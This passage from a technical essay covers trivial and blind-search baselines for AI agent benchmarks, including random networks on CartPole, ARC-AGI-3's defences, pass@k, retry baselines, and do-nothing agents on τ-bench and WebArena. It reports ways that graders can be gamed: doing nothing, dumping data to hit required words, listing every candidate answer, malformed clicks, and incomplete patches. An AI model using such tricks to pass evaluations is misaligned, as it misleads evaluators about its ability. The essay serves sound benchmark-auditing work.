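2. Draw every weight at random from a standard normal distribution, and repeat until there are 10,000 networks of that design.
3. Run each network for 20 episodes without changing its weights.
4. Record each network's average score, how much its score varies, and the share of networks that solve the task.

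On CartPole, over 3% of the networks with no hidden layer succeeded, so trying a hundred of them gives at least a 95% chance of finding one that succeeds. The first success takes about 33 networks on average, or about 660 episodes, because each network plays 20. An evaluator should compare that figure with the number of episodes a learning algorithm uses in training, including those its developers used to choose its settings. Oller and colleagues point out that published results often leave out the episodes used to choose settings.

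The choice of network can determine whether a baseline search finds a solution. In a task where an underpowered car with continuous engine control has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, none of the 10,000 networks without a hidden layer scored above zero. The best network with two hidden layers scored 96, above the 90 that counts as a solution. Fewer than about ten of the 10,000 reached 90, so the task is far less trivial than CartPole. Testing a single design would have missed the solution or overstated how simple a controller could be.

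Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, turned this kind of experiment into a single number. Policy information capacity measures how much knowing a network's weights reveals about its score:

I(R; Θ) = H(R) − E[H(R | Θ)].

Here R is the score in one episode, Θ is the set of weights, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose half of all random networks always win and half always lose. The uncertainty about a random network's result is one bit, and knowing the weights removes all of it, so the capacity is one bit. If instead every network wins half its episodes by luck, knowing the weights removes none of the uncertainty and the capacity is zero. The average score is 50% in both cases, but a learner can improve by choosing better weights only in the first.

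Capacity doesn't distinguish control over high scores from control over low ones. Furuta and colleagues therefore define a variant that replaces the score with the probability that an episode was optimal, which rises exponentially as the score approaches the maximum. Across a range of control tasks, this variant matched the results of real learning algorithms better than the alternatives they tried. Both measures describe how easily a learner can find a good policy, so they complement the floor but can't replace it.

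### The effective horizon and GORP

Laidlaw and colleagues developed the effective horizon to explain why learning algorithms need so many fewer steps than the worst-case count of A^T action sequences suggests. It rests on a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP, which builds a plan one action at a time:

1. From the current position, list every sequence of the next k actions. With A actions to choose from, there are A^k sequences.
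2. Play each sequence m times, continuing with random actions until the episode ends.
3. Average the total reward that followed each sequence.
4. Fix the first action of the best sequence as the next action in the plan, and repeat from the new position.

An episode has T steps, and the algorithm chooses T actions in turn, so it uses T²A^k m steps in total. If m is the smallest number of random playouts that gives at least an even chance of finding the best plan, the effective horizon is

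H = k + log_A(m),

for whichever k makes H smallest. The total number of steps is then T²A^H. The horizon H thus takes the place of T in the exponent, and a game with a small H is easy for this method even if it lasts a long time.

The seven-move game shows how rewards change H. If the only reward comes from the one winning sequence, a random playout after the right first move wins once in 4,096 tries. With k = 1, the algorithm needs thousands of playouts per action, and H is between six and seven, close to the full length of the game. If the player instead gets a point for every correct move until the first mistake, one playout of each action is enough to identify the correct one, so H is 1 and the game takes 7² × 4 = 196 steps.

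When k = 1, the algorithm chooses the action with the best average result under random play. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated these averages exactly for their 155 deterministic environments. Always choosing that action was optimal in 104 of them, about two-thirds. The learning algorithm PPO solved 77% of those 104 environments but only 29% of the others.

The effective horizon, H, also predicted how many steps PPO would need. In environments where PPO learned to play optimally, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers of steps was 0.81, compared with 0.26 when the prediction was the number of state-action pairs multiplied by episode length. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, H is at most 10.2, which gives an upper bound of about 180 million steps. This is over 100 times what PPO needed, but far closer than the worst-case figure.

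GORP uses rewards to decide what to do next, so it belongs in a separate column for reward-following programs, not with the blind searchers. It is most useful where a benchmark gives points along the way. The floor can be high even when the effective horizon is large. In the seven-move game with one reward, GORP would need hundreds of thousands of steps, while a state-graph explorer in the 50-room version needs at most 1,400.

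### What these measures miss for language-model agents

Laidlaw and colleagues' analysis covers only deterministic environments, and calculating the effective horizon exactly requires a table of every state. The analysis also leaves out generalisation, the ability to use what worked in one state in similar states. Language-model agents rely heavily on generalisation because they usually face tasks they have never seen.

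Random play is also a poor stand-in for how a language model explores. GORP can use another policy for its playouts, and a capable one can greatly lower H. If a model picks the right move 80% of the time in the seven-move game, a playout after the right first move wins 26% of the time instead of once in 4,096. About five playouts per action are then enough, and H falls to about 2. But this value depends on both the model and the game, so it doesn't measure how well a blind searcher would score.

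*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extends the two-thirds result to language models that solve maths problems. Each token is an action, each different text is a different state, and the only reward is a pass or fail for the final answer. The paper proves that in such tasks, choosing the action with the highest value under random play is always optimal. That value is the chance that a random continuation ends in a correct answer, so it is zero only when no correct answer can be reached. Choosing the highest-valued action therefore never leads to a dead end while a correct answer is still reachable.

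The proof depends on the reward being pass-or-fail. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another leads to 100 routes, of which one gives 10 and the rest give nothing. The second action's average reward under random play is only 0.1, so the rule picks the first and misses the 10.

Choosing tokens uniformly at random couldn't measure these values in practice, because if a correct answer needs one particular sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a random continuation succeeds about once in 10⁴⁷ tries. He and colleagues instead estimate the values with the language model's own parameters, so the method draws on the model's earlier training. The method beat existing training methods by 8.2 percentage points on problems from three maths competitions. This supports its use for training, but it doesn't show that blind search can solve competition problems.

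Language models can also explore less than a random agent. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measures action coverage, the share of available actions that an agent has tried. In a task with 20 options of unknown value, Gemma2 27B, a 2024 model, tried only about 60% of them because it kept returning to the best option it had found so far. A no-repeat searcher covers all 20 in 20 tries. An evaluator can calculate action coverage from an agent's logs and report it next to the baseline's. An agent that scores well with low coverage probably used clues, while one that scores badly with low coverage may have missed options that a simple search would have found.

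### Common faults

The most damaging fault is giving the baseline fewer steps than the agent. This often happens by accident, when the agent's software retries failed actions without counting them or a developer raises the agent's step limit late in a project. Counting calls to the environment, rather than turns in the agent's log, will catch both problems.

A faulty reset can help or hurt a searcher. If a door stays open from the previous episode, a random agent keeps progress it should have lost, and its success rate climbs from one episode to the next. When resets work, a blind searcher that keeps no memory between episodes should show no such trend. In a deterministic environment, the evaluator can also replay the same actions after a reset and check that every observation matches.

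Reading the baseline's failures can reveal other bugs. Patrol missed some CDs on a desk in ALFWorld because the desk shared a location with the drawer where Patrol was standing. The command to go to the desk returned "Nothing happens.", so Patrol never looked there. This bug could also make an agent lose the game.

A result from a single seed can be meaningless. Wang trained the same 8-billion-parameter model by the same method with three different seeds. Two runs ended with a success rate of zero, and the third reached 85%. Small test sets are also risky. One of Wang's agents scored 10.4% on a series of 16-game tests, which looked no better than chance, but 24.3% on 140 games. Blind searchers take little compute to run, so there is little reason to give them only a few seeds or episodes.

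Tuning on the test tasks can distort the floor in either direction. Suppose ten sweep orders each have a true success rate of 50%, and an evaluator tries them all on 50 tasks. If their results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 61% by luck. Using that score as the floor would be unfair to the agent. The evaluator should choose the strongest searcher on separate development tasks and then run it once on the test tasks. The agent's developers should follow the same rule, because an agent tuned on the test tasks can beat an untuned baseline without being any better at search.

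## How ARC-AGI-3 was built to resist blind search

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that test whether an AI agent can work out unfamiliar rules as efficiently as a person. In a 2025 preview, a random agent did about as well as a system built on a language model, and the top entries were search programs. Its developer, the ARC Prize Foundation, released the full version in March 2026 with much stricter scoring.

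### The games

Each game shows the agent a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 possible colours. On each turn the agent presses one of up to five keys, undoes its last move or clicks a cell, though most games allow only some of these actions. Nothing changes between turns. The agent gets no instructions and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning.

A game has several levels, and later levels add new rules to the earlier ones. On the first level of ls20, a game Rudakov and colleagues describe, the player changes the shape of a key to open an exit. The second level adds pellets that refill the player's supply of steps, and the third also requires the key to have the right colour.

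The games give feedback on progress only when a level is completed, so a program that follows rewards has no guidance within a level. The preview games were also deterministic, which suits a state-graph explorer.

### The 2025 preview

The preview competition ran for 30 days in July and August 2025, with three public games and three private ones. The organisers ranked entries by private levels completed and used action counts only to break ties. Entries could take up to 96,000 steps per game, so wasteful searching carried almost no penalty.

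Rudakov and colleagues compared their explorer with a random agent and with the best language-model entry, which used GPT-4.1 to write code for playing the games.

| Searcher | Steps per game | Private levels | Public levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 system | about 4,000 | 5 | no result |
| Random agent | 4,000 | 6 | 3 |
| State-graph explorer | 4,000 | 10 | 9 |
| State-graph explorer | up to 96,000 | 16 | 14 |

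In its full runs, the explorer typically solved more than half of the 52 levels, although it had no training and didn't try to work out the rules.

The random agent and the GPT-4.1 system differ by only one level, and the system's score comes from a single official run, while the random agent's is the median of five runs. That is too little evidence to conclude that random play was better, but it is enough to show that the system's five levels were no evidence of skill.

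The explorer's lead is much larger, but part of it comes from choosing among fewer actions. When Rudakov and colleagues let the random agent click on whole objects instead of single pixels, it solved five levels of one public game and two of another. The full explorer did no better on those two games with the same number of steps. The explorer also sorts objects into five tiers by size, shape and colour and clicks the most button-like ones first, so it isn't strictly blind.

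The explorer came third in the official competition, even though a bug meant it solved only 12 private levels. When an action reset the level, the explorer didn't mark that action as tried. If that action was also the nearest untried one to the start, the explorer kept going back to it.

The winner, StochasticGoose, completed 18 levels with a neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a graph of the states it had seen. The Foundation says in the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* that both explored as many actions as possible, hoping to find a winning combination by chance.

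### Screening levels with random play

For the full release, the Foundation's software tests every game with random play. A random agent first plays for up to 50,000 steps, and the software checks that the agent hasn't beaten any level. In a second run of 1,000,000 steps, the agent must not beat any level after the first. The software uses a third run of the same length mainly to find crashes and other faults.

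A million steps without a win may not be enough to show that a level meets the Foundation's threshold of 1 win in 10,000 attempts. If each attempt lasts 100 steps, the run contains 10,000 attempts, and the 95% upper bound on the win rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that attempt length, the test would need about three million steps without a win to establish that the level meets the threshold.

The Foundation therefore also maps levels as graphs. Its software starts from the reset position, tries the valid actions in each state, records where they lead, and marks the states where the level ends.

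A fully explored state graph gives the exact probability that a random agent wins. This probability is 1 at a winning state and 0 at a losing state. At any other state, it is the average of the win probabilities of the states its actions lead to. For example, if one of a state's four actions wins, one loses and two change nothing, its win probability P satisfies P = ¼ + ½P, so P is ½. If the graph is incomplete, counting every unexplored branch as a loss gives a lower bound on the win probability, and counting every one as a win gives an upper bound.

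A random agent has exactly a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of ls20 on each attempt, about 28 times the threshold. If an attempt lasts 100 steps, the agent would have a 76% chance of winning at least once in 50,000 steps. The benchmark includes the level anyway because first levels serve as tutorials, and the designers accept that a random agent will sometimes win one.

The designers also tried to prevent a fixed script, like Patrol in ALFWorld, from working across games. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions.

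### Scoring by the number of actions

The new scoring method compares the agent with people who were also playing the game for the first time. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The human baseline for a level, *h*, is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent that completes the level in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above 100% so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it scores 1%.

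The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. In a five-level game, the weights add up to 15, so an agent that completes only level 1, the tutorial, scores at most 1/15, or 6.7%, and one that completes the first two levels scores at most 20%. This limits how much an agent can score from the levels it is most likely to complete by luck.

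Finally, the Foundation stops an agent once it has used more than five times as many actions as a human on a level. It introduced this cut-off mainly to save money, since testing a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The Foundation argues in its report that the effect on scores is negligible, because an agent that needs five times as many actions as a human earns only 4% for the level.

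That argument leaves out the later levels. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on four levels of a five-level game but needs six times as many actions on level 2. It would score 87% without the cut-off, but only 6.7% if the cut-off ended its game on level 2. The cut-off can therefore greatly reduce the score of a skilled agent that gets stuck once, though it reduces a blind searcher's score very little.

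### A systematic explorer under the new rules

As in the seven-move game, a state-graph explorer can solve levels that random play rarely wins. A random agent wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts, but the preview explorer solved it in all five runs, in a median of 124 steps. It also solved the second level in all five runs, in about 3,200 steps.

The limit on actions is a much stronger defence. In the game vc33, people need about 50 actions to complete level 6. The explorer solved that level in four of five runs, taking a median of 69,000 actions. Under the 2026 rules, the Foundation would stop it after about 250 actions. Even without the cut-off, it would score about 0.00005% for the level.

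The explorer would probably not get that far. It took a median of 321 steps on level 4 of vc33, so it would finish in time only if the human baseline there were at least 65 actions, which is more than people need on level 6. On level 1, it took a median of nine steps, while people need fewer than five. If the baseline were four, the explorer would score 20%. These estimates assume that the levels are the same in the preview and the full release.

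Whether other levels are vulnerable also depends on the human baseline. Suppose a level has a baseline of 50 actions, which allows the agent 250. If the level has 100 reachable states with four actions in each, the explorer can test at most 250 of the 400 state-action pairs, and fewer in practice because it spends some actions moving between states. With only 30 states, there are 120 pairs, and the explorer may well test them all. Resets don't help much, because each one uses an action and, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, restarts only the current level.

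The Foundation could have measured how many actions systematic exploration needs on each level, because the software that maps levels is itself a state-graph explorer. The published acceptance threshold covers only random play.

Few measured scores exist for blind searchers on the released games. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) tested a random agent on five public games, and the agent scored zero. It had only 200 steps per game and one random seed, so its score is a weak estimate of the floor.

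Liew also entered a Kaggle competition with a program based on breadth-first search, which tries all short action sequences before longer ones. It scored 0.30% on hidden games. Liew interprets the listed score of 0.30 as 30%, but Kaggle reports these scores as percentages. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that the June 2026 prize winner scored 1.21%. Liew's program switched to a heuristic planner when its search failed, so even 0.30% may overstate what breadth-first search achieved by itself.

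Liew claims that trivial strategies can beat all 25 public games, ten of them with a single blind action. But a game with six or more levels can't legitimately end after one action. Liew also found that a click without coordinates bypasses 18 of the games, which suggests a software fault. A random agent that sends only valid clicks would never find such a fault, so evaluators should test malformed actions too.

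### Whether the score punishes necessary exploration

An agent can't know the rules of an unfamiliar game in advance, so it has to use some of its actions to learn them. Squaring the efficiency increases the penalty for extra exploration, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as people do gets a quarter of the credit.

The designers argue that the human baseline already includes exploration, because the testers had never seen the games either. The Foundation separately estimates the fewest actions a player who already knew the rules would need. Agents don't have to match that lower number, so they can explore as much as a typical successful tester without losing marks. The report defends squaring by arguing that a linear score would give 50% to an agent that needed twice as many actions as the human baseline, making it harder to distinguish an agent close to human performance from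 a much worse one.

This answers the objection only if an agent and a person start with similar information. People saw the games as pictures, while a language model may receive a list of 4,096 numbers. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several formats. With raw numbers, the model failed after 200 to 300 actions. With an image, it needed 12 to 24 actions, or six when it could also write and run code. Banwait ran only one trial per format, but the difference is large enough to suggest that some apparent over-exploration comes from difficulty interpreting the board.

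Wasteful exploration and clumsy play can also produce the same score. Suppose people use 20 actions to learn a level's rules and another 10 to win it. An agent that explores for 50 actions and then wins in 10 scores 25%. So does an agent that learns the rules in 20 actions but takes another 40 to win. Evaluators have to read the action logs to tell which happened.

The leading models of late 2026 lose few points to exploration. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The designers had expected AI systems to solve games but to need far more actions than people. They now say this is still true of brute-force programs, but that a leading model is generally about as efficient as a person once it understands a game's rules.

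### Scores by the end of 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported no higher scores for the next generation. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 7.78% as the best verified score in July. The December figures below come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

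| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what information the model retains. Under the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. It contains no strategies for ARC-AGI-3, so the scores near 100% don't depend on a harness designed for these games.

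Before ARC Prize began reporting both scores, people disagreed about whether to allow these memory features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that turning them on tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In one game, no leading model had solved any level beyond the first under the official harness, but Sol solved all six with both features on. A model that loses its earlier reasoning may repeat failed experiments, like the program that keeps no record of which drawers it has opened.

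Kaggle entrants face tighter limits, since their agents must play the hidden games offline, on one graphics processor, within nine hours. ARC Prize (2026) describes the top three entries from June, all of which used language models. The runner-up kept one technique from blind search. If clicking a type of object never changed anything, the agent stopped clicking that type for the rest of the level.

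Scores under these limits rose from 1.21% in June to 72.56% for the final winner in December. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reports an agent that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tests its ideas about a game's rules with short runs of actions, then records which ones it has confirmed and which it has ruled out.

Harnesses made for the benchmark did well earlier, but mostly on the 25 public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a July score of 100% for a system called Tycho, at a cost of $2,986. Public scores are weaker evidence of skill because the public games are easier and developers can study them in advance. To demonstrate this, the ARC Prize Foundation published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

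A harness that works on one game may not help on another. Before release, the Foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness from researchers at Duke University. The model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

### Searching a copy of the game

An agent can search its own copy of a game without using up any actions, as the agent in *Memento 3* does. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a harness around this idea. The agent writes its theory of the rules as a program and checks it against every move it has made so far. It can then search the program for a plan, using exhaustive methods such as breadth-first search. As the agent carries out the plan, the harness stops it at the first result the program didn't predict.

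With Schema, models scored between 86.1% and 99.2% on the public games, depending on the model and its settings. The same models scored 45.4% to 62.3% in ordinary coding tools and at most 20.2% in the basic harness. With Claude Fable 5, Schema used 57% as many actions as the human baseline across all 183 levels.

Zeng and colleagues also tested how much each part of the harness matters on the ten hardest public games, using Claude Opus 4.8. The full system scored 72.9%. Without the search tools it scored 59.2%, and when the agent had to describe the rules in prose instead of code, it scored 58.8%. On level 5 of ls20, the agent without search tools began with a program that correctly predicted all 252 moves it had made. It still took 233 actions to finish the level, while the agent that could search took 65.

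## Baselines for coding, web and question-answering benchmarks

On a coding task or a question about a website, a blind-search program can submit answers until a test accepts one, guess from a short list, do nothing, or generate every short program and keep those that fit the examples. It uses these methods because such tasks have no area to sweep and an evaluator can rarely list their states. The coverage ratio still applies, with N as the number of possible answers and B as the number of submissions.

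### Pass@k and its estimator

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over a benchmark's tasks. It became a standard score for code after *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports that the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval's 164 short Python problems with one attempt, 46.8% with ten and 72.3% with a hundred.

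If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The evaluator doesn't know p, so they make n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the number c that succeed. Using c/n in place of p gives an answer that is too low on average. The Codex paper uses an unbiased estimator instead:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

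where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt failed. Each group is itself a sample of k independent attempts, so on average this share equals (1 − p)^k. The formula is the one for a searcher that tries k of n candidates without repeats when c of them are targets.

For example, suppose p is ½, so the true pass@2 is 75%, and the evaluator estimates it from two attempts. Both attempts fail a quarter of the time, one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. Substituting c/n for p gives estimates of 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, which average 62.5% when weighted by their probabilities. The unbiased estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for a weighted average of 75%.

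The n in the formula has to be the number of separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k: Measuring Reliability and Security of Agentic Code Generation* (2026) warns against using the number of test cases run on a single program instead. A program that passes eight of its ten tests is wrong, but entering n = 10, c = 8 and k = 5 would give it a pass@5 of 100%.

### When extra tries should count

Pass@k is a fair score if the user can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with a thorough set of tests or a mathematician with a proof checker can discard failed attempts. A customer asking whether a ticket is refundable can't tell which of ten replies is right, so pass@10 is a poor measure of how well the system would serve that customer.

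Many real checkers fall between these cases. Suppose a model writes a correct program 30% of the time, and the available tests accept every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones. Each try then has a 30% chance of producing a correct program that the tests accept and a 7% chance of producing a wrong one that they accept. The first accepted program is therefore correct only 81% of the time, however many tries the user allows. With ten tries, the user ends up with a correct program 80% of the time, while pass@10 is 97%.

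Checkers that accept incomplete solutions are common. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) audited DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with handwritten checks, by removing one block of changes at a time from the reference solutions. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still received full marks. More retries give an agent more chances to find an incomplete solution that passes.

When a question has few possible answers, pass@k can measure little except the number of tries. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a small language model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model's pass@k reached 100% with 8,192 tries per problem. A program that tried each of the 30 values would also reach 100%, with at most 30 tries per problem.

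*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 to limit the effect of guessing. But the safe limit depends on the number of possible answers. With 30 equally likely answers, even random guessing that can repeat earlier guesses succeeds 66% of the time within 32 tries.

Dragoi and colleagues propose a different score, Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Random guessing among 30 answers gives a pass@100 of 97% but a Cover@0.2 of zero, because each guess is right only 3% of the time. On harder variants of five kinds of maths problem, the untrained model had a Cover@0.2 of 14.9% and a Cover@0.8 of 1.1%. The most successful training method raised these to 33.6% and 23.3%.

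Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). When k is 1, every threshold counts equally. As k grows, nearly all the weight moves to thresholds close to zero, where a single lucky answer is enough to count a problem as solved.

### Retry baselines

A retry baseline shows whether the software built around a language model adds anything beyond extra tries. It differs from blind search because the model uses the task description on every attempt. It also avoids the main weakness of pass@k, because the answer is chosen using only the tests that the agent can see.

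Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, ran this comparison on HumanEval. They tested three agents that were then prominent. LDB debugs failed programs, LATS searches through alternative solutions, and Reflexion writes notes on what went wrong. The baselines used the example tests supplied with each problem:

- *Retry* calls the same model up to five times, stopping when a program passes the example tests. It keeps the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero.
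- *Warming* does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5 over the attempts, so that later programs differ more.
- *Escalation* starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

Over five runs of all 164 problems, warming with GPT-4 did not differ significantly in accuracy from the best of the complex agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. Escalation was more accurate than a version of LDB built on GPT-3.5 and cost less than half as much. The gains that researchers had credited to debugging and reflection could therefore have come from extra tries, though Kapoor and colleagues left open whether these techniques help on harder tasks.

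*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) reports a similar result for newer models on harder problems. It used 216 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, with a limit of $2 or 50 model calls per problem. Independent attempts solved more problems than SWE-agent, which writes and debugs code in a terminal, and more than three SWE-agent runs that each had a third of the money.

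That comparison matched the methods on dollar cost and model calls but not on submissions. Independent sampling could submit up to 50 programs to the official judge and counted as a success if one was accepted. The three smaller runs could submit three final programs, and the single run could submit one. Codeforces contestants lose points or time for rejected submissions, so some of the advantage of retrying may come from submitting without a penalty.

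Dong and Shigida also give a rule for choosing which method to repeat under a large budget. If one run costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the best method is the one with the highest value of −ln(1 − p)/c. Suppose a single call succeeds 20% of the time for $0.10, while an agent succeeds 60% of the time for $0.60. The values are 2.2 and 1.5, so repeating the single call is better. Six calls cost as much as one agent run, and at least one of them succeeds 74% of the time. The rule assumes that attempts are independent and that a checker picks out the successes. Repeating the call doesn't help on a task that the model fails every time.

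*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) made cost a standard part of agent comparisons. It reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks and plots accuracy against cost. In most comparisons, telling a model to reason for longer lowered its accuracy, so a larger budget doesn't guarantee a higher score even for a capable agent.

### The do-nothing agent

τ-bench tests customer-service agents that talk to a simulated customer and change records in a database. Some requests break the company's rules, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The original scoring compared the final database with the correct one and, on some tasks, looked for required words in the agent's replies. If the correct outcome was to change nothing and no words were required, an agent that never responded received full marks.

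Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran such an agent in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. An agent that dumped the whole database into its reply passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because the reply contained the required words.

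On Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, 13 of the 26 entries score below 38%, the score of a program that does nothing. One of them is GPT-5, which scored 30% with one set of supporting software but 48% with another. An agent can fall below 38% by granting requests it should refuse, so a low score doesn't show that it has less skill than the do-nothing program, and the raw percentage is a poor measure of skill.

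τ-bench also reports pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, as a measure of reliability. Since the do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, it scores 38% for any k. An ordinary agent's pass^k falls as k rises, so a stricter reliability test makes the do-nothing agent look better by comparison.

Later versions only partly fixed the problem. *τ²-Bench* (2025) split the scoring into separate checks on the database, the information given to the customer, the actions taken and other behaviour described in plain language. These checks could catch an agent that never looks up a booking, but only if they count towards the score. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found in November 2026 that doing nothing still earned full marks on 23 airline tasks. If the airline set still has 50 tasks, as the original did, an agent that does nothing would score 46%. Inspect Evals, a public collection of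 benchmark software, reports 58% for GPT-5.

Under the same assumption, GPT-5 passed 29 tasks. A silent agent could also pass between 2 and 23 of these, so GPT-5's success rate on the 27 tasks that a silent agent fails could be anywhere from 22% to 100%. Publishing separate scores for the two groups would show the actual rate.

In 2026 the benchmark's developer, Sierra, released a third version. The *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes corrections to wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks, but does not mention the do-nothing agent. An agent can still pass a sample task in EvalScope's *tau3 bench* documentation by doing nothing. The customer wants to cancel a booking, and a plain-language check states that the agent should refuse. But the score depends only on the database and any information the agent must give the customer, and this task requires none. Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline,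 clean)* instead keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks, dropping those with faults such as wrong answer keys. A cleaned set needs its own do-nothing run, because an agent may still pass a task with a correct answer key by doing nothing.

Web benchmarks can have the same fault. In WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites, some questions have "N/A" as the right answer. Zhu and colleagues found that the language model that graded these questions accepted empty replies, so an agent that did nothing passed about 4.4% of tasks.

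Coding benchmarks are usually safer because their tests fail until someone changes the code. Zhang, Bai and colleagues submitted an empty patch for each of 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs. The empty patch consistently failed 138, and they excluded the other two because the test results varied between runs. A do-nothing baseline also failed all 72 command-line tasks they kept from two other benchmarks.

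An agent can also score well when its supporting software does the task for it. ComtradeBench asks an agent to collect trade records from an unreliable data service and remove duplicates. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports that two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8. The software around the models already handled retries and duplicates. The scoring also checked the submission's format without comparing its contents with the true records, so an empty file with a tidy log scored 65%. When the models had to decide how to handle retries and duplicates themselves and the scoring used the true records, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 97%.

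### Guessable answers

If a question has N equally likely answers and allows one submission, guessing scores 1/N on average, which is 25% for a question with four options and 0.1% for one whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Real answers are rarely equally likely. If 5% of the answers in a benchmark are the number 2, a program that always answers 2 scores 5%, however wide the range of allowed answers is.

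FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems that Epoch AI released in 2024. Its rule of thumb for problem writers is that nobody should have more than a 1% chance of guessing an answer without doing most of the work. This limit keeps guessing from adding much to a score based on one submission. If an evaluator accepted any of 100 independent guesses, a guesser with a 1% chance each time would get about 63% of the problems right.

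An agent can also fit many guesses into one reply. If a grader only checks whether the reply contains the correct answer, an agent that lists all the candidates is certain to pass. Zhu and colleagues found this weakness in WebArena and τ-bench. They recommend questions that an agent can't answer with a list, and answers complex enough to make guessing impractical. A baseline that lists every plausible answer on the page will show whether a grader has this weakness.

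Code lets an agent test candidate answers before submitting one. For example, a question might ask for the smallest positive whole number n for which n² + n + 41 is not prime. A person might notice that n = 40 gives 41², while a short program can try 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches 40. Both submit one answer, but the program has checked 40 candidates. At a million checks a second, it could check 600 million in ten minutes.

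A simple enumeration program isn't entirely blind, because someone has to turn the question into a test that a computer can run. It may be a good solution if the benchmark is meant to measure practical problem-solving. But if the claim is about mathematical insight, the evaluator should report the enumeration program's score or choose numbers large enough to make enumeration fail.

Programming contests use time limits to reject brute-force solutions. A program that compares every pair in a list of 100,000 numbers makes about five billion comparisons, which is too slow for a typical limit of a few seconds. With only 1,000 numbers it makes about 500,000, so it would pass if the test inputs were that small. In Dong and Shigida's tests, slow algorithms, including brute-force ones, were the most common fault that an AI judge identified in SWE-agent's failed runs, at 19.3%. The inputs in those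 tests were evidently large enough to make many slow programs exceed the time limit. An evaluator can check whether this is true of another problem set by submitting a correct but deliberately slow solution to each problem.

### Program search on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3 that has no moves or levels. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. There are far too many possible output grids to find the right one by guessing, but there may be few enough simple rules to test them all.

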